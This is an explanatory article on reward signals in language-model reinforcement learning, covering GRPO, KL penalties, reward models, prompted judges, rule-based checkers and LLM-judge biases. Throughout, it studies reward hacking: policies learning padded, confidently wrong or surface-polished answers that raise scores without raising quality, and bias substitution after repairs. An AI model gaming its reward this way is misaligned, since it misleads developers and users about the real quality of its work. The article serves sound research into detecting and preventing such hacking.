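# Why single reward signals fail in training language models, and whether combining them helps

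## What gives a language model its reward during training?

Reinforcement learning comes late in a language model's training, after the model has learned to write fluent text and follow instructions by imitating examples. In this stage, the model writes its own answers to a set of prompts, a separate system gives each answer a numerical score, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*. Any source of scores is a *reward signal*.

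Developers first used the method for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish. Readers can say which poem they prefer, but nobody could write down the rule. Reinforcement learning has since spread to mathematics and programming, where a program can often check the result. In both settings, the score is the only information about quality that enters the update, so if the scores for some kind of answer are wrong, the policy learns the error.

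### From four answers to one update

Take a single prompt: a train covers 150 km in 2 hours 30 minutes; what is its average speed? The right answer is 60 km/h. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt gives different answers on different tries. Suppose four tries give these:

- A divides 150 by 2.5 and ends with "60 km/h".
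- B multiplies instead of dividing and ends with "375 km/h".
- C uses the right method and ends with "one kilometre per minute", which is the same speed.
- D takes 2 hours 30 minutes to be 2.3 hours and presents "65.2 km/h" at the end of a long, confident, neatly laid-out solution.

Suppose also that the reward signal is a small program that compares the last line with the stored answer "60 km/h". The program gives A a 1 and everything else a 0, including C, which is correct.

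The simplest way to use these scores is *best-of-n*, which means sampling n answers and keeping only the one with the highest score. Here n is 4 and A has the highest score. Best-of-n filters the model's answers without changing its weights. Lambert notes that companies use related techniques in the expensive tiers of their chat products.

Training has to change the weights, and for that the algorithm needs to know which answers to encourage and how strongly. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model for mathematics. GRPO compares each answer with the others that the policy wrote for the same prompt. Its *advantage* is the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation:

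$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

For the train question, the rewards for A, B, C and D are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so A gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and B, C and D each get about −0.58. The update then raises the probability of every token in A and lowers the probability of every token in the others, with a cap on how much one update can change them. C gets the same negative advantage as B, even though C is a correct answer.

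*OR Else* (2026) points out that implementations use different conventions for the standard deviation (dividing by three instead of four inside the formula would give advantages of 1.5 and −0.5), and that programmers add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero when all the rewards are equal. In that case every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from that prompt.

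Dividing by the group's standard deviation can make a single answer's advantage much larger. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question. If one of the 64 is right and scores 1 while the rest score 0, its advantage is about 7.9, compared with 1 for a right answer in a group that splits evenly. Lambert describes this as a bias towards prompts where almost all answers are right or almost all are wrong, and reports a proposal to drop the division. Dropping it has a drawback, because a lone success on a hard problem may be just what the policy should learn from. But if the lone success is a scoring mistake, the wrongly accepted answer gets the same advantage of 7.9.

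### How far the policy has moved

Each update is small, but thousands of them add up. The usual measure of the total is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler) between the current policy π and a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

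Here x is the prompt and the sum runs over all possible answers y. Suppose the four answers above are the only possible ones and the reference model gives each a probability of 25%. After some training, the policy gives A 70% and the others 10% each. The KL divergence is then 0.7 × ln 2.8 + 0.3 × ln 0.4, about 0.45. It would be zero if the policy still matched the reference model, and it gets large when the policy often produces answers that the reference model almost never produced. Nobody can sum over all possible answers, so engineers sample answers from the policy and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

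Many training runs penalise the policy for this distance. With the *KL penalty*, the algorithm maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. *DeepSeekMath* used a β of 0.04. The reasoning is that developers trained or designed the reward signal around text much like the reference model's, so its scores deserve more trust close to the starting point. However, the penalty limits how far the policy moves regardless of direction. In the toy case, moving 70% of the probability to D, the polished wrong answer, gives the same KL divergence of 0.45 as moving it to A.

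It also slows learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) observe in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it may not improve the final model, and that recent projects have stopped using it for tasks with rule-based rewards. They add that going without it is riskier when the score comes from a learned model or a judge.

### Where the score comes from

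Almost all reward signals for language models belong to one of three kinds, and the train question looks different under each.

A **learned reward model** is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Developers usually build it from an existing language model by replacing the part that predicts the next token with a small layer that produces a score. The training data are comparisons: someone reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the *Bradley–Terry model*, which says that the probability of preferring answer i to answer j depends only on the difference between their scores:

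$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i} + e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}$$

Training adjusts the network to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For a pair where the rater chose c over d, the loss is the negative logarithm of P(c ≻ d), which is small when the network scores c well above d.

Suppose a reward model gives our four answers scores of 1, −3, 0 and 2. The formula then gives a probability of about 73% that a rater would prefer D to A. Only the differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to all four would change neither that probability nor the GRPO advantages. Best-of-4 now picks D, which is wrong. GRPO gives D an advantage of about 1.07 and A about 0.53, so training would encourage the confident mistake twice as strongly as the right answer.

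These numbers are invented, but this type of error is familiar. A reward model can grade anything that people can compare, including tone and style, but it learns only from what raters happened to like. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists an authoritative tone and tidy formatting among the surface features that win approval and that a policy can learn to produce for their own sake. A second source of error gets worse during training. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) points out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so a reward model's training data covers only a tiny fraction of them. As the policy changes, its texts become less like those in the comparison data, and the reward model has to extrapolate.

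The comparisons are the main expense. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more as of 2026, sometimes above ten dollars, and the cost of an AI comparison at less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, he says human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are consistent but share systematic biases. Noise tends to average out over a large dataset, but the reward model learns the systematic biases. Once trained, the reward model takes little compute to run because it reads each answer once and generates no text.

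A **prompted judge** doesn't need a set of comparisons to train on. It is an ordinary language model with written instructions on how to grade. The instructions may ask it to pick the better of two answers or to mark a single answer. They may also include a reference answer or a *rubric*, a list of criteria written for that particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a ten-item rubric for a request for five obscure artifacts to put in a museum exhibition. Some items are hard rules, such as naming exactly five distinct artifacts, and others are softer principles, such as clear organisation.

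If the reference answer is "60 km/h", a competent judge should accept C, "one kilometre per minute", because it is the same speed. This tolerance for different wordings is a judge's main advantage. A judge can also grade things that no program can check and that nobody has collected comparisons for, such as whether a proof holds together. Ackermann and colleagues mention that one judge can combine objective criteria, such as a correct result, with subjective ones, such as clear reasoning.

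Setting up a judge takes almost no work, but running one takes more computation than running a reward model, because a judge often writes an explanation before its verdict and must grade every answer in every group. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on a training system for AI agents, names this computation as a primary bottleneck. Judges are also expected to make both random errors, where the same answer gets different grades on different runs, and systematic ones. Pan and colleagues cite a preference for the judge's own writing and, when the judge compares two answers, for the one in a certain position. Lambert writes that judges tend to score lower than trained reward models on the benchmarks for testing reward models.

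A **rule-based checker** is a program that applies a fixed test, such as matching a number, running unit tests on code, or confirming that the answer has the required layout. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits such rewards with zero latency and unlimited scalability, which is about right for matching a number but too generous for running a large test suite. A checker still usually takes the least time and compute of any option, and it always gives the same answer the same score. However, someone first has to supply the correct answers or write the tests.

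A checker can grade an answer only if the question has an unambiguous answer and the response is in a form the program can read. Our checker failed on C because the response was not in such a form. Developers reduce such failures by requiring a fixed format or by using a language model to grade answers. In *Adaptive Deep Reasoning* (2025), a fairly small model with 7 billion parameters compares each answer with the reference, and the paper reports that it is more accurate than rules on complex formulas and special formats. *AgentOmnia* keeps the rules and sends an answer to a judge only when the rule fails to run. This would not have helped with C, because our rule ran but gave the wrong result.

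Checkers also make the opposite error, accepting answers they should reject. A program that checks only the last line gives full marks to a lucky guess or to invented reasoning that happens to end at 60. Wang and colleagues use this point to dispute the common assumption that checkable rewards can't be exploited. The share of wrong answers that a checker or judge accepts is its *false positive rate*. In training, false positives are often the more worrying kind of error, because the policy learns to repeat what was accepted.

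### When the score and the quality disagree

All three kinds of signal are substitutes for the *true reward*, which nobody can compute directly. The true reward is the quality that developers want, here a correct and honestly derived speed. The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without improving the true reward.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that they rank in opposite orders:

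$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A policy that always answers like A and one that always answers like D are such a pair, because the reward model above scores D higher even though A is actually better.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where the owner values each clean room at 1. If the proxy gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen, it misses some distinctions but never ranks a worse result above a better one. If it rewards only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic (proxy 1, true 1) above cleaning the other two rooms (proxy 0, true 2), so the pair of proxy and true rewards is hackable. An incomplete proxy can therefore be safe, but a small change can make it unsafe.

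The safe cases disappear once policies can act at random, as language models do. Skalse and colleagues prove that over the set of all such policies, a proxy can avoid every reversal only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. For example, suppose the proxy and the true reward have the same best policy and the same worst policy, and a third policy lies 30% of the way from worst to best by the proxy and 70% by the true reward. A policy that tosses a fair coin, then follows the best policy on heads and the worst on tails, lies at 50% on both scales. This mixture scores higher than the third policy under the proxy but lower under the true reward, which is a reversal. The two rewards can avoid all reversals only if every policy lies at the same point on both scales.

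This standard is strict, arguably too strict, as the paper concedes. It counts a pair as hackable even when the only reversals involve policies that training would never reach, so a hackable pair may never be hacked in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, instead defines reward hacking as occurring when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward below that of a base policy, such as the model before training. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict of the two definitions.

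The choice of definition can change whether a training run counts as hacking. Suppose accuracy, the true reward, rises from 40% to 60% and then falls to 50% while the proxy keeps climbing. The fall is a reversal as Skalse and colleagues define it, because the final policy scores higher than the earlier one on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, the run involves no hacking, because accuracy still ends above its initial 40%. Researchers call the stretch in which the proxy rises and the true reward falls *overoptimisation*, and they have measured its curve in controlled experiments.

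### Two reasons to use more than one signal

Since every signal has errors, developers often combine several. They do this for two different reasons, which are easy to confuse.

One reason to combine signals is to measure the same quality more reliably. On the train question, the checker wrongly rejects C and the reward model wrongly favours D, while a judge with the reference answer would probably get both right. Merging signals can cancel some of their mistakes if they make them on different answers. Each signal has a *failure profile*, meaning the kinds of error it makes and the conditions under which it makes them, and merging helps to the extent that these profiles differ. If three reward models are trained on comparisons from raters who all like confident formatting, all three may put D above A, and then their average will too.

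The other reason is to reward different qualities at once. Many mathematics runs add a reward for format to a reward for correctness, as Ackermann and colleagues describe. The format term isn't meant to improve the estimate of whether the answer is right. If the two terms carry equal weight, a wrong answer in the required format scores 1, the same as a right answer in the wrong format. The sum is therefore a worse measure of correctness than the correctness term alone, and it gives the policy a second, easier way to earn reward.

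Real systems often mix several kinds of reward signal and also reward several separate qualities. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a family of Chinese language models, combines rules, human feedback and AI feedback, and presents the mixture as a more robust training signal. The hybrid system in its successor's report, *GLM-5* (2026), mixes kinds of signal and also rewards three separate qualities. When a model trained this way turns out well, we can't tell from the result alone which of the two practices was responsible.

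Developers may combine rewards to measure one quality better or to cover several qualities, and evidence for one of these reasons does not support the other. If an average of five reward models takes longer to exploit than a single one, that does not show that adding a score for tone to a score for correctness is safe. And if a model becomes both more accurate and more pleasant after its developers add a reward for tone, neither score has become harder to exploit. Testing whether the merged score is a better measure requires comparing it with the true reward, on answers from a policy that has trained against that score. When the aim is to improve several qualities, each must be measured separately, because the total can rise while one of them falls.

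## Why does optimising against one learned reward model go wrong?

A learned reward model can agree with human raters on most comparisons and still be a poor training target. Developers measure its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, but training pushes the policy towards whatever answers score highest, and these can be unlike any in the set. An error that affected one comparison in a thousand may then affect most of the policy's answers.

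### Where the errors come from

Part of the trouble is plain selection. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus a random error. The top scorer out of many answers is probably good, but it has probably also had a lucky error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this out for normally distributed quality X and an independent error Z. If both average zero, the expected quality of an answer that scores x̂ is

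$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

When quality and error vary equally, half of any high score is error, but a higher score still means higher quality on average. So selecting among independent errors of this kind can't explain why the true reward would fall.

The true quality of the policy's outputs can fall once the reward model's errors change along with the policy. Where the reward model has to extrapolate beyond its comparison data, it scores some outputs far too highly, and training pushes the policy towards those outputs.

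The reward model also learns features that merely correlate with quality, and length is the classic example. In *ODIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on about 22,000 human comparisons of chatbot answers. Raters had preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs. The reward model picked the preferred answer 86.8% of the time when it was the longer one, but only 39.3% of the time when it was the shorter one, which is worse than chance. The overall accuracy of 70.1% doesn't reveal this gap. A policy trained against such a model can raise its score just by writing more.

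Newer reward models have different faults from older ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading a major benchmark. The models scored three answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems: a wrong answer, a concise right answer and a padded version of the right answer. An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones penalised them, sometimes so heavily that a concise wrong answer outscored a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and had overcorrected. All five models also gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated flatly than when they began with an admission of doubt. Adding such an admission to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average, so a policy trained on these scores would learn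 to sound confident.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Paying people to judge answers from every stage of training, to trace how the true reward changes, is expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to measure how the "true" reward changed.

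It rose and then fell. The curves fit two simple formulas when distance is measured as d = √KL, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. For best-of-n,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

and for reinforcement learning,

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy. The coefficient α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method.

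If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the gold reward under best-of-n is d − 0.25d², which peaks at 1 when d = 2. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 means a KL of 4 and an n of about 147. Beyond that, a larger n makes the result worse on average. The gold reward falls back to its starting value at d = 4, but reaching that point would take about 24 million samples per prompt, so a user of best-of-n is unlikely to lose the whole gain this way.

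The logarithm makes the decline under reinforcement learning more gradual. If we reuse the same two numbers, only to compare the shapes, the curve peaks at d ≈ 20 and returns to zero at d ≈ 55. But reinforcement learning also reaches much larger KL divergences. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, while best-of-n's grows with the logarithm of n. The same KL value therefore doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation under the two methods.

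Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. They also found that a larger policy doesn't exploit the reward model much faster. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same.

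The weak point is the gold model, which is itself a neural network related to the proxies and lacks the noise in human judgement, so the fitted coefficients shouldn't be applied to human judges. The general pattern of a rise and then a fall has held up better. Wang and colleagues report in their survey that it recurs across alignment methods and model sizes.

### How much optimisation the data can support

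In the 2022 experiment, more comparisons helped, but the coefficients followed no clear pattern, so the effect of data remained uncertain. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) provides a law for this effect.

Their starting point is a simple selection problem. If the quality of possible answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the best of n answers is on average about σ√(2 log n) above the mean. This accounts for the early part of the 2022 curves, where gold reward rises in proportion to √KL. But M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and carry no information about any others. In this model, therefore, no policy can do better than pick the best of the answers the comparisons covered. Putting the two limits together gives

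$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\,\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where K is the KL budget and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The same bound holds when the preference labels are noisy.

Because the data term is logarithmic, collecting more comparisons raises the ceiling on the gain only slowly. With p set to 1 for simplicity, going from 30,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data term from 11.0 to 13.3 and the ceiling by about 10%. This tenfold increase also justifies only about 2.3 more units of KL divergence. Raising the KL budget by more than that risks overoptimisation, and raising it by less leaves some of the available improvement unused.

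A gold model with 70 billion parameters labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on them. The researchers then looked for the highest gold reward that best-of-n could reach with each amount of data, M, trying n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, against 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and fit slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy. For the larger proxies, √(log M) had a clearer advantage over log M. The evidence for some kind of logarithmic growth is therefore very strong, but the evidence for the exact form is weaker.

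The 2026 work still has the early √KL rise, but its safe distance depends on the data instead of being fixed. Its theorem only caps the gain, so it doesn't explain the later fall. Aouad and colleagues didn't train any policies. They used best-of-n and an idealised version of KL-penalised training, computed by reweighting a pool of sampled answers. They list human preferences and real policy training as next steps.

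### When a KL penalty fails to protect

Limiting the KL divergence is meant to limit the damage from a wrong reward, but whether it does depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the score as true quality plus error, and distinguishes heavy-tailed from light-tailed errors. Errors are *heavy-tailed* if their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential function as their size grows, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

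If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model, with answers no better than the original's. Such a policy nearly always answers as the original model would, but very occasionally produces an answer with a huge error. For example, suppose an answer from the original model has an error above t with probability 1/t³. A policy that produces errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers adds at least 10 points to its average score at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that produces errors above 100,000 in 0.01% of its answers also adds at least 10 points, but at a KL divergence of about 0.0024. If the probability were instead e^−t, which is light-tailed, either policy would have a KL divergence of about 10 and so incur a much larger penalty.

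Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true quality without limit. For heavy-tailed errors, they prove only that the bad policies exist, and training might never find them.

In a test of two open reward models for heavy tails, most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, including the one for ordinary text written by a chat model. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found none worth exploiting. Producing the best one in 1% of answers would have required a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by a few hundredths of a point.

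If real reward models have light-tailed errors, the fall in gold reward in the 2022 experiment needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think the errors there depended on the quality of the answer. In their small example, errors average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre answers have any error, and those errors are large. The highest scores then go almost entirely to mediocre answers. Padding is an everyday form of this dependence, because the extra words that raise the score also make the answer worse. It is also possible that a better search would find heavy-tailed errors in real reward models, or that the models in the 2022 experiment had them.

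### How current reward models do under attack

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of such weaknesses, as the length example showed. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, which tests for them directly. Each of its 1,203 pairs has a good answer and a "hacked" one with a single deliberate flaw. The 13 kinds of flaw include invented authority, missing reasoning steps and answers to a slightly different question. About two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. For these, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, a language model rewrote each good answer to introduce the flaw, and law students reviewed the results. The hacked versions are on average only 1% longer, so length doesn't help to identify them.

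The researchers ran eight open reward models on the 967 pairs they had held out for testing. The table shows the share of pairs in which each model gave the good answer the higher score. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Worst kind of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3 | 0.6B | 67.5% | 33.9% |
| InternLM2 | 1.8B | 70.0% | 45.7% |
| GRM-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 74.2% | 21.4% |
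| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2 | 3B | 82.8% | 65.7% |
| RM-Mistral | 7B | 71.0% | 43.5% |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | 8B | 71.8% | 40.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1 | 8B | 84.1% | 60.9% |
| InternLM2 | 20B | 79.9% | 61.4% |

Five of the eight reward models score below chance on at least one kind of flaw. The lowest score, 21.4%, is for answers stripped of necessary caveats, which fits the bias against hedging that Fein and colleagues found. Below-chance results matter most for training because the reward model is then rewarding the flaw. The benchmark doesn't measure how quickly a policy would find these weaknesses, since people and a language model wrote the hacked answers and no policy was trained on the scores.

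### Repairs that keep a single reward model

**Size and data.** In the 2022 experiment, proxies that were larger or trained on more data reached higher peaks of gold reward. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but going over the same comparisons four times made no difference. The returns to data are logarithmic, though, and in the table above a model with 20 billion parameters does worse than one with 3 billion. Developers can also collect fresh human comparisons on the current policy's answers and retrain the reward model. This directly addresses the extrapolation problem, although Wang and colleagues report that the gains shrink with each round.

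**KL penalties.** Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. The policy followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence but stopped sooner. They warn that this may depend on their training settings. *ODIN* reports that a stronger penalty kept answers from growing longer, but the answers also won fewer comparisons. Stopping early is still valuable when nobody knows where gold reward peaks. In experiments by Ackermann and colleagues with a 3-billion-parameter policy, the policy's answers beat the reference answers 44.2% of the time without a penalty and 52.8% of the time with a well-tuned one.

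Using a different measure of distance from the reference policy can prevent the reward hacking that heavy-tailed errors allow. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes only that the proxy correlates with the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and trains for the worst true reward consistent with that assumption. This leads to a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence. That divergence squares the new policy's probabilities before dividing by the reference policy's, so it penalises any large increase in the probability of something the reference policy almost never did. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy with errors above 1,000 in 1% of its answers has a KL divergence of only 0.15 but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. Across five reward-hacking environments inspired by real-world problems, the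 method gave better worst-case results than an earlier chi-squared penalty.

**Bounded rewards.** If extreme scores are the least trustworthy, training can stop paying extra for them. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, subtract the score of a reference answer and squash the difference into the range from 0 to 1:

$$r_{\text{RL}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

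The reward here is the probability, under the Bradley–Terry model, that a rater would prefer the policy's answer to the reference answer. Increasing the difference between the two answers' scores from 0 to 2 raises the reward from 0.50 to 0.88, but increasing it from 4 to 6 adds less than 0.02.

The main test used a policy of 2 billion parameters and PPO, an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict future reward. After one pass through the data, the policy trained on raw scores won 0.1% of length-adjusted comparisons with the model it started from, while the policy trained on the bounded reward won 70.8%. Clipping scores to a band around their running average gave a win rate of 0%, possibly because the band moves up with the scores.

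The gain was smaller with GRPO, which has no second network to destabilise and already rescales scores within each group. The formula also never changes the order of answers to a prompt, so best-of-n would pick the same answer as before. A bounded reward weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores but doesn't correct any of the reward model's mistakes. It can even add a mistake. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would disregard huge gains and losses if its reward were capped.

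**Gradient regularisation.** Ackermann and colleagues start from the idea that exploits tend to sit on sharp peaks, where a tiny change to an answer causes a big jump in its score. If true quality varies smoothly, a jump like that must be an error. They therefore subtract a penalty for steepness from the average proxy reward J:

$$J - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla J\rVert^2$$

∇J is the gradient, which measures how much J changes with small changes in the policy's weights, and γ sets the strength. This method gave 59.2% on the task where a KL penalty gave 52.8%. Its advantage over the KL penalty was under two percentage points for policies of 1.5 and 0.5 billion parameters. The language model that judged these comparisons had also supplied the preference data, so it served as the gold model. The method adds little computation compared with generating answers.

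The theory supports the method less firmly than the results do. It assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise, which text doesn't have, and it covers only sharp errors in the reward model. If a reward model gives a high score to a broad region of bad answers, the method could steer the policy into that region, and the low gradient there would hide the error. Ackermann and colleagues raise this possibility but say they didn't see it.

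**Separating length from quality.** The methods so far leave the reward model's faults in place. *ODIN* tries to remove one of them, the tendency to score longer responses higher. It gives the reward model two outputs whose sum has to predict human preferences. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length output and train the policy on the other.

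The correlation between score and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01 on one standard rank measure, while overall accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight students preferred answers from policies trained with ODIN to answers of similar length from policies trained with an ordinary length penalty. However, the bias towards longer answers shrank less than the correlation suggests. When the better answer was the shorter one, ODIN's reward model picked it only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3%.

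Fu and colleagues later included ODIN in their comparison, with a different policy and dataset. It won no comparisons, and its answers were about four times as long as the starting model's, longer than those of any other method they tried. A rival's implementation may not show ODIN at its best, but the result shows that its correction for length doesn't automatically transfer to other settings.

**Editing the reward head.** A reward model's last step is usually very simple. The network turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers h, and the score is a weighted sum of them, w · h. The weights w are the *reward head*. Liu, Bo and colleagues take pairs where the reward model was fooled and compute the average difference between h for the hacked answer and h for the good one. This gives a direction for each kind of flaw. They then remove the part of w that lies along those directions:

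$$w_{\text{new}} = w - s\,P\,w$$

P projects onto the directions and s sets the strength of the edit. Nothing needs retraining, and a small set of examples is enough.

The edit raised the share of correct rankings on the targeted kinds of flaw by an average of 21.1 percentage points, 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuning attempts on similar examples. It changed little on other kinds of flaw, where five models improved by up to about four points and three worsened by up to two. The method requires access to a model's weights, and it can only fix known flaws because it needs examples of each one.

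Fein and colleagues use almost the same arithmetic, but remove the directions from h instead of w. This reduced biases related to length, hedging and answer position, but had little effect on sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) or the tendency to favour the writing style of particular language models. These two biases seem too entangled with everything else in the network for one direction to capture them.

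Removing one bias can also create another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, with and without a length penalty. The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same. Without the penalty, neither confidence nor accuracy moved from the starting level, so the penalty was the cause. Once length stopped raising the reward, the policy raised it by expressing more confidence instead.

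A developer who checked only the average length would have called this repair a success. Lamparth and colleagues prove more generally that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a bias that has been removed from one that has moved elsewhere, even if the true reward of every test answer is known. Detecting the difference requires optimising a policy against the repaired reward model and measuring several features of its answers besides the one under repair. None of the 30 published repairs they examined came with enough information to tell which had happened. The edited reward heads haven't been tested this way either, since Liu, Bo and colleagues did not train a policy against them.

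## What mistakes does a prompted judge make on ordinary answers?

A prompted judge makes mistakes even when nobody has trained a policy to exploit it. Researchers look for these mistakes by giving judges a fixed set of answers whose quality is known. They compare the verdicts with the known labels, or change one detail, such as the order of two answers, and count how many verdicts change. In most of these tests, the judge has to choose the better of two answers. A judge that supplies rewards often grades one answer at a time, so not every documented error matters in training.

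### Matching human taste and spotting the right answer

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared in pairs. According to *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), they found that strong judges agreed with people nearly as often as people agreed with each other, but that judges were also biased by an answer's position and length.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench in March and April 2026. They also used JudgeBench, whose 350 items are labeled for objective correctness rather than taste. The table shows eight of the judges. To measure position bias, they showed each pair of answers in both orders and recorded how far the win rate of the answer shown first was from 50%.

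| Judge | Agreement with people (MT-Bench) | Correct verdicts (JudgeBench) | Position bias (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 80.4% | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 84.5% | 79.1% | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% | 5.7 |
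| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 64.5% | 19.2 |

All 21 judges scored between 78.8% and 85.1% on MT-Bench. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites figures showing that people agree with each other on 81–82% of such pairs of answers, so the benchmark has little room to separate a good judge from a mediocre one. On JudgeBench, the weakest judges did only somewhat better than chance. Scores there rose over three generations of OpenAI models, from 66.7% for GPT-4o to 75.1% for GPT-4.1 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4, while the same models' MT-Bench scores barely changed.

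The likely reason is that judging correctness without a reference answer takes much of the skill needed to solve the problem. Any judge can see that answer D to the train question is neatly laid out, but to reject it, a judge must notice that 2 hours 30 minutes isn't 2.3 hours. On a problem it can't solve, a judge must rely mostly on the surface of the answers, so irrelevant details can decide the verdict. The effect of answer order fits this explanation. Swapping the two answers changed 9% of the median judge's verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the share rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench, changed fewer verdicts there than on MT-Bench.

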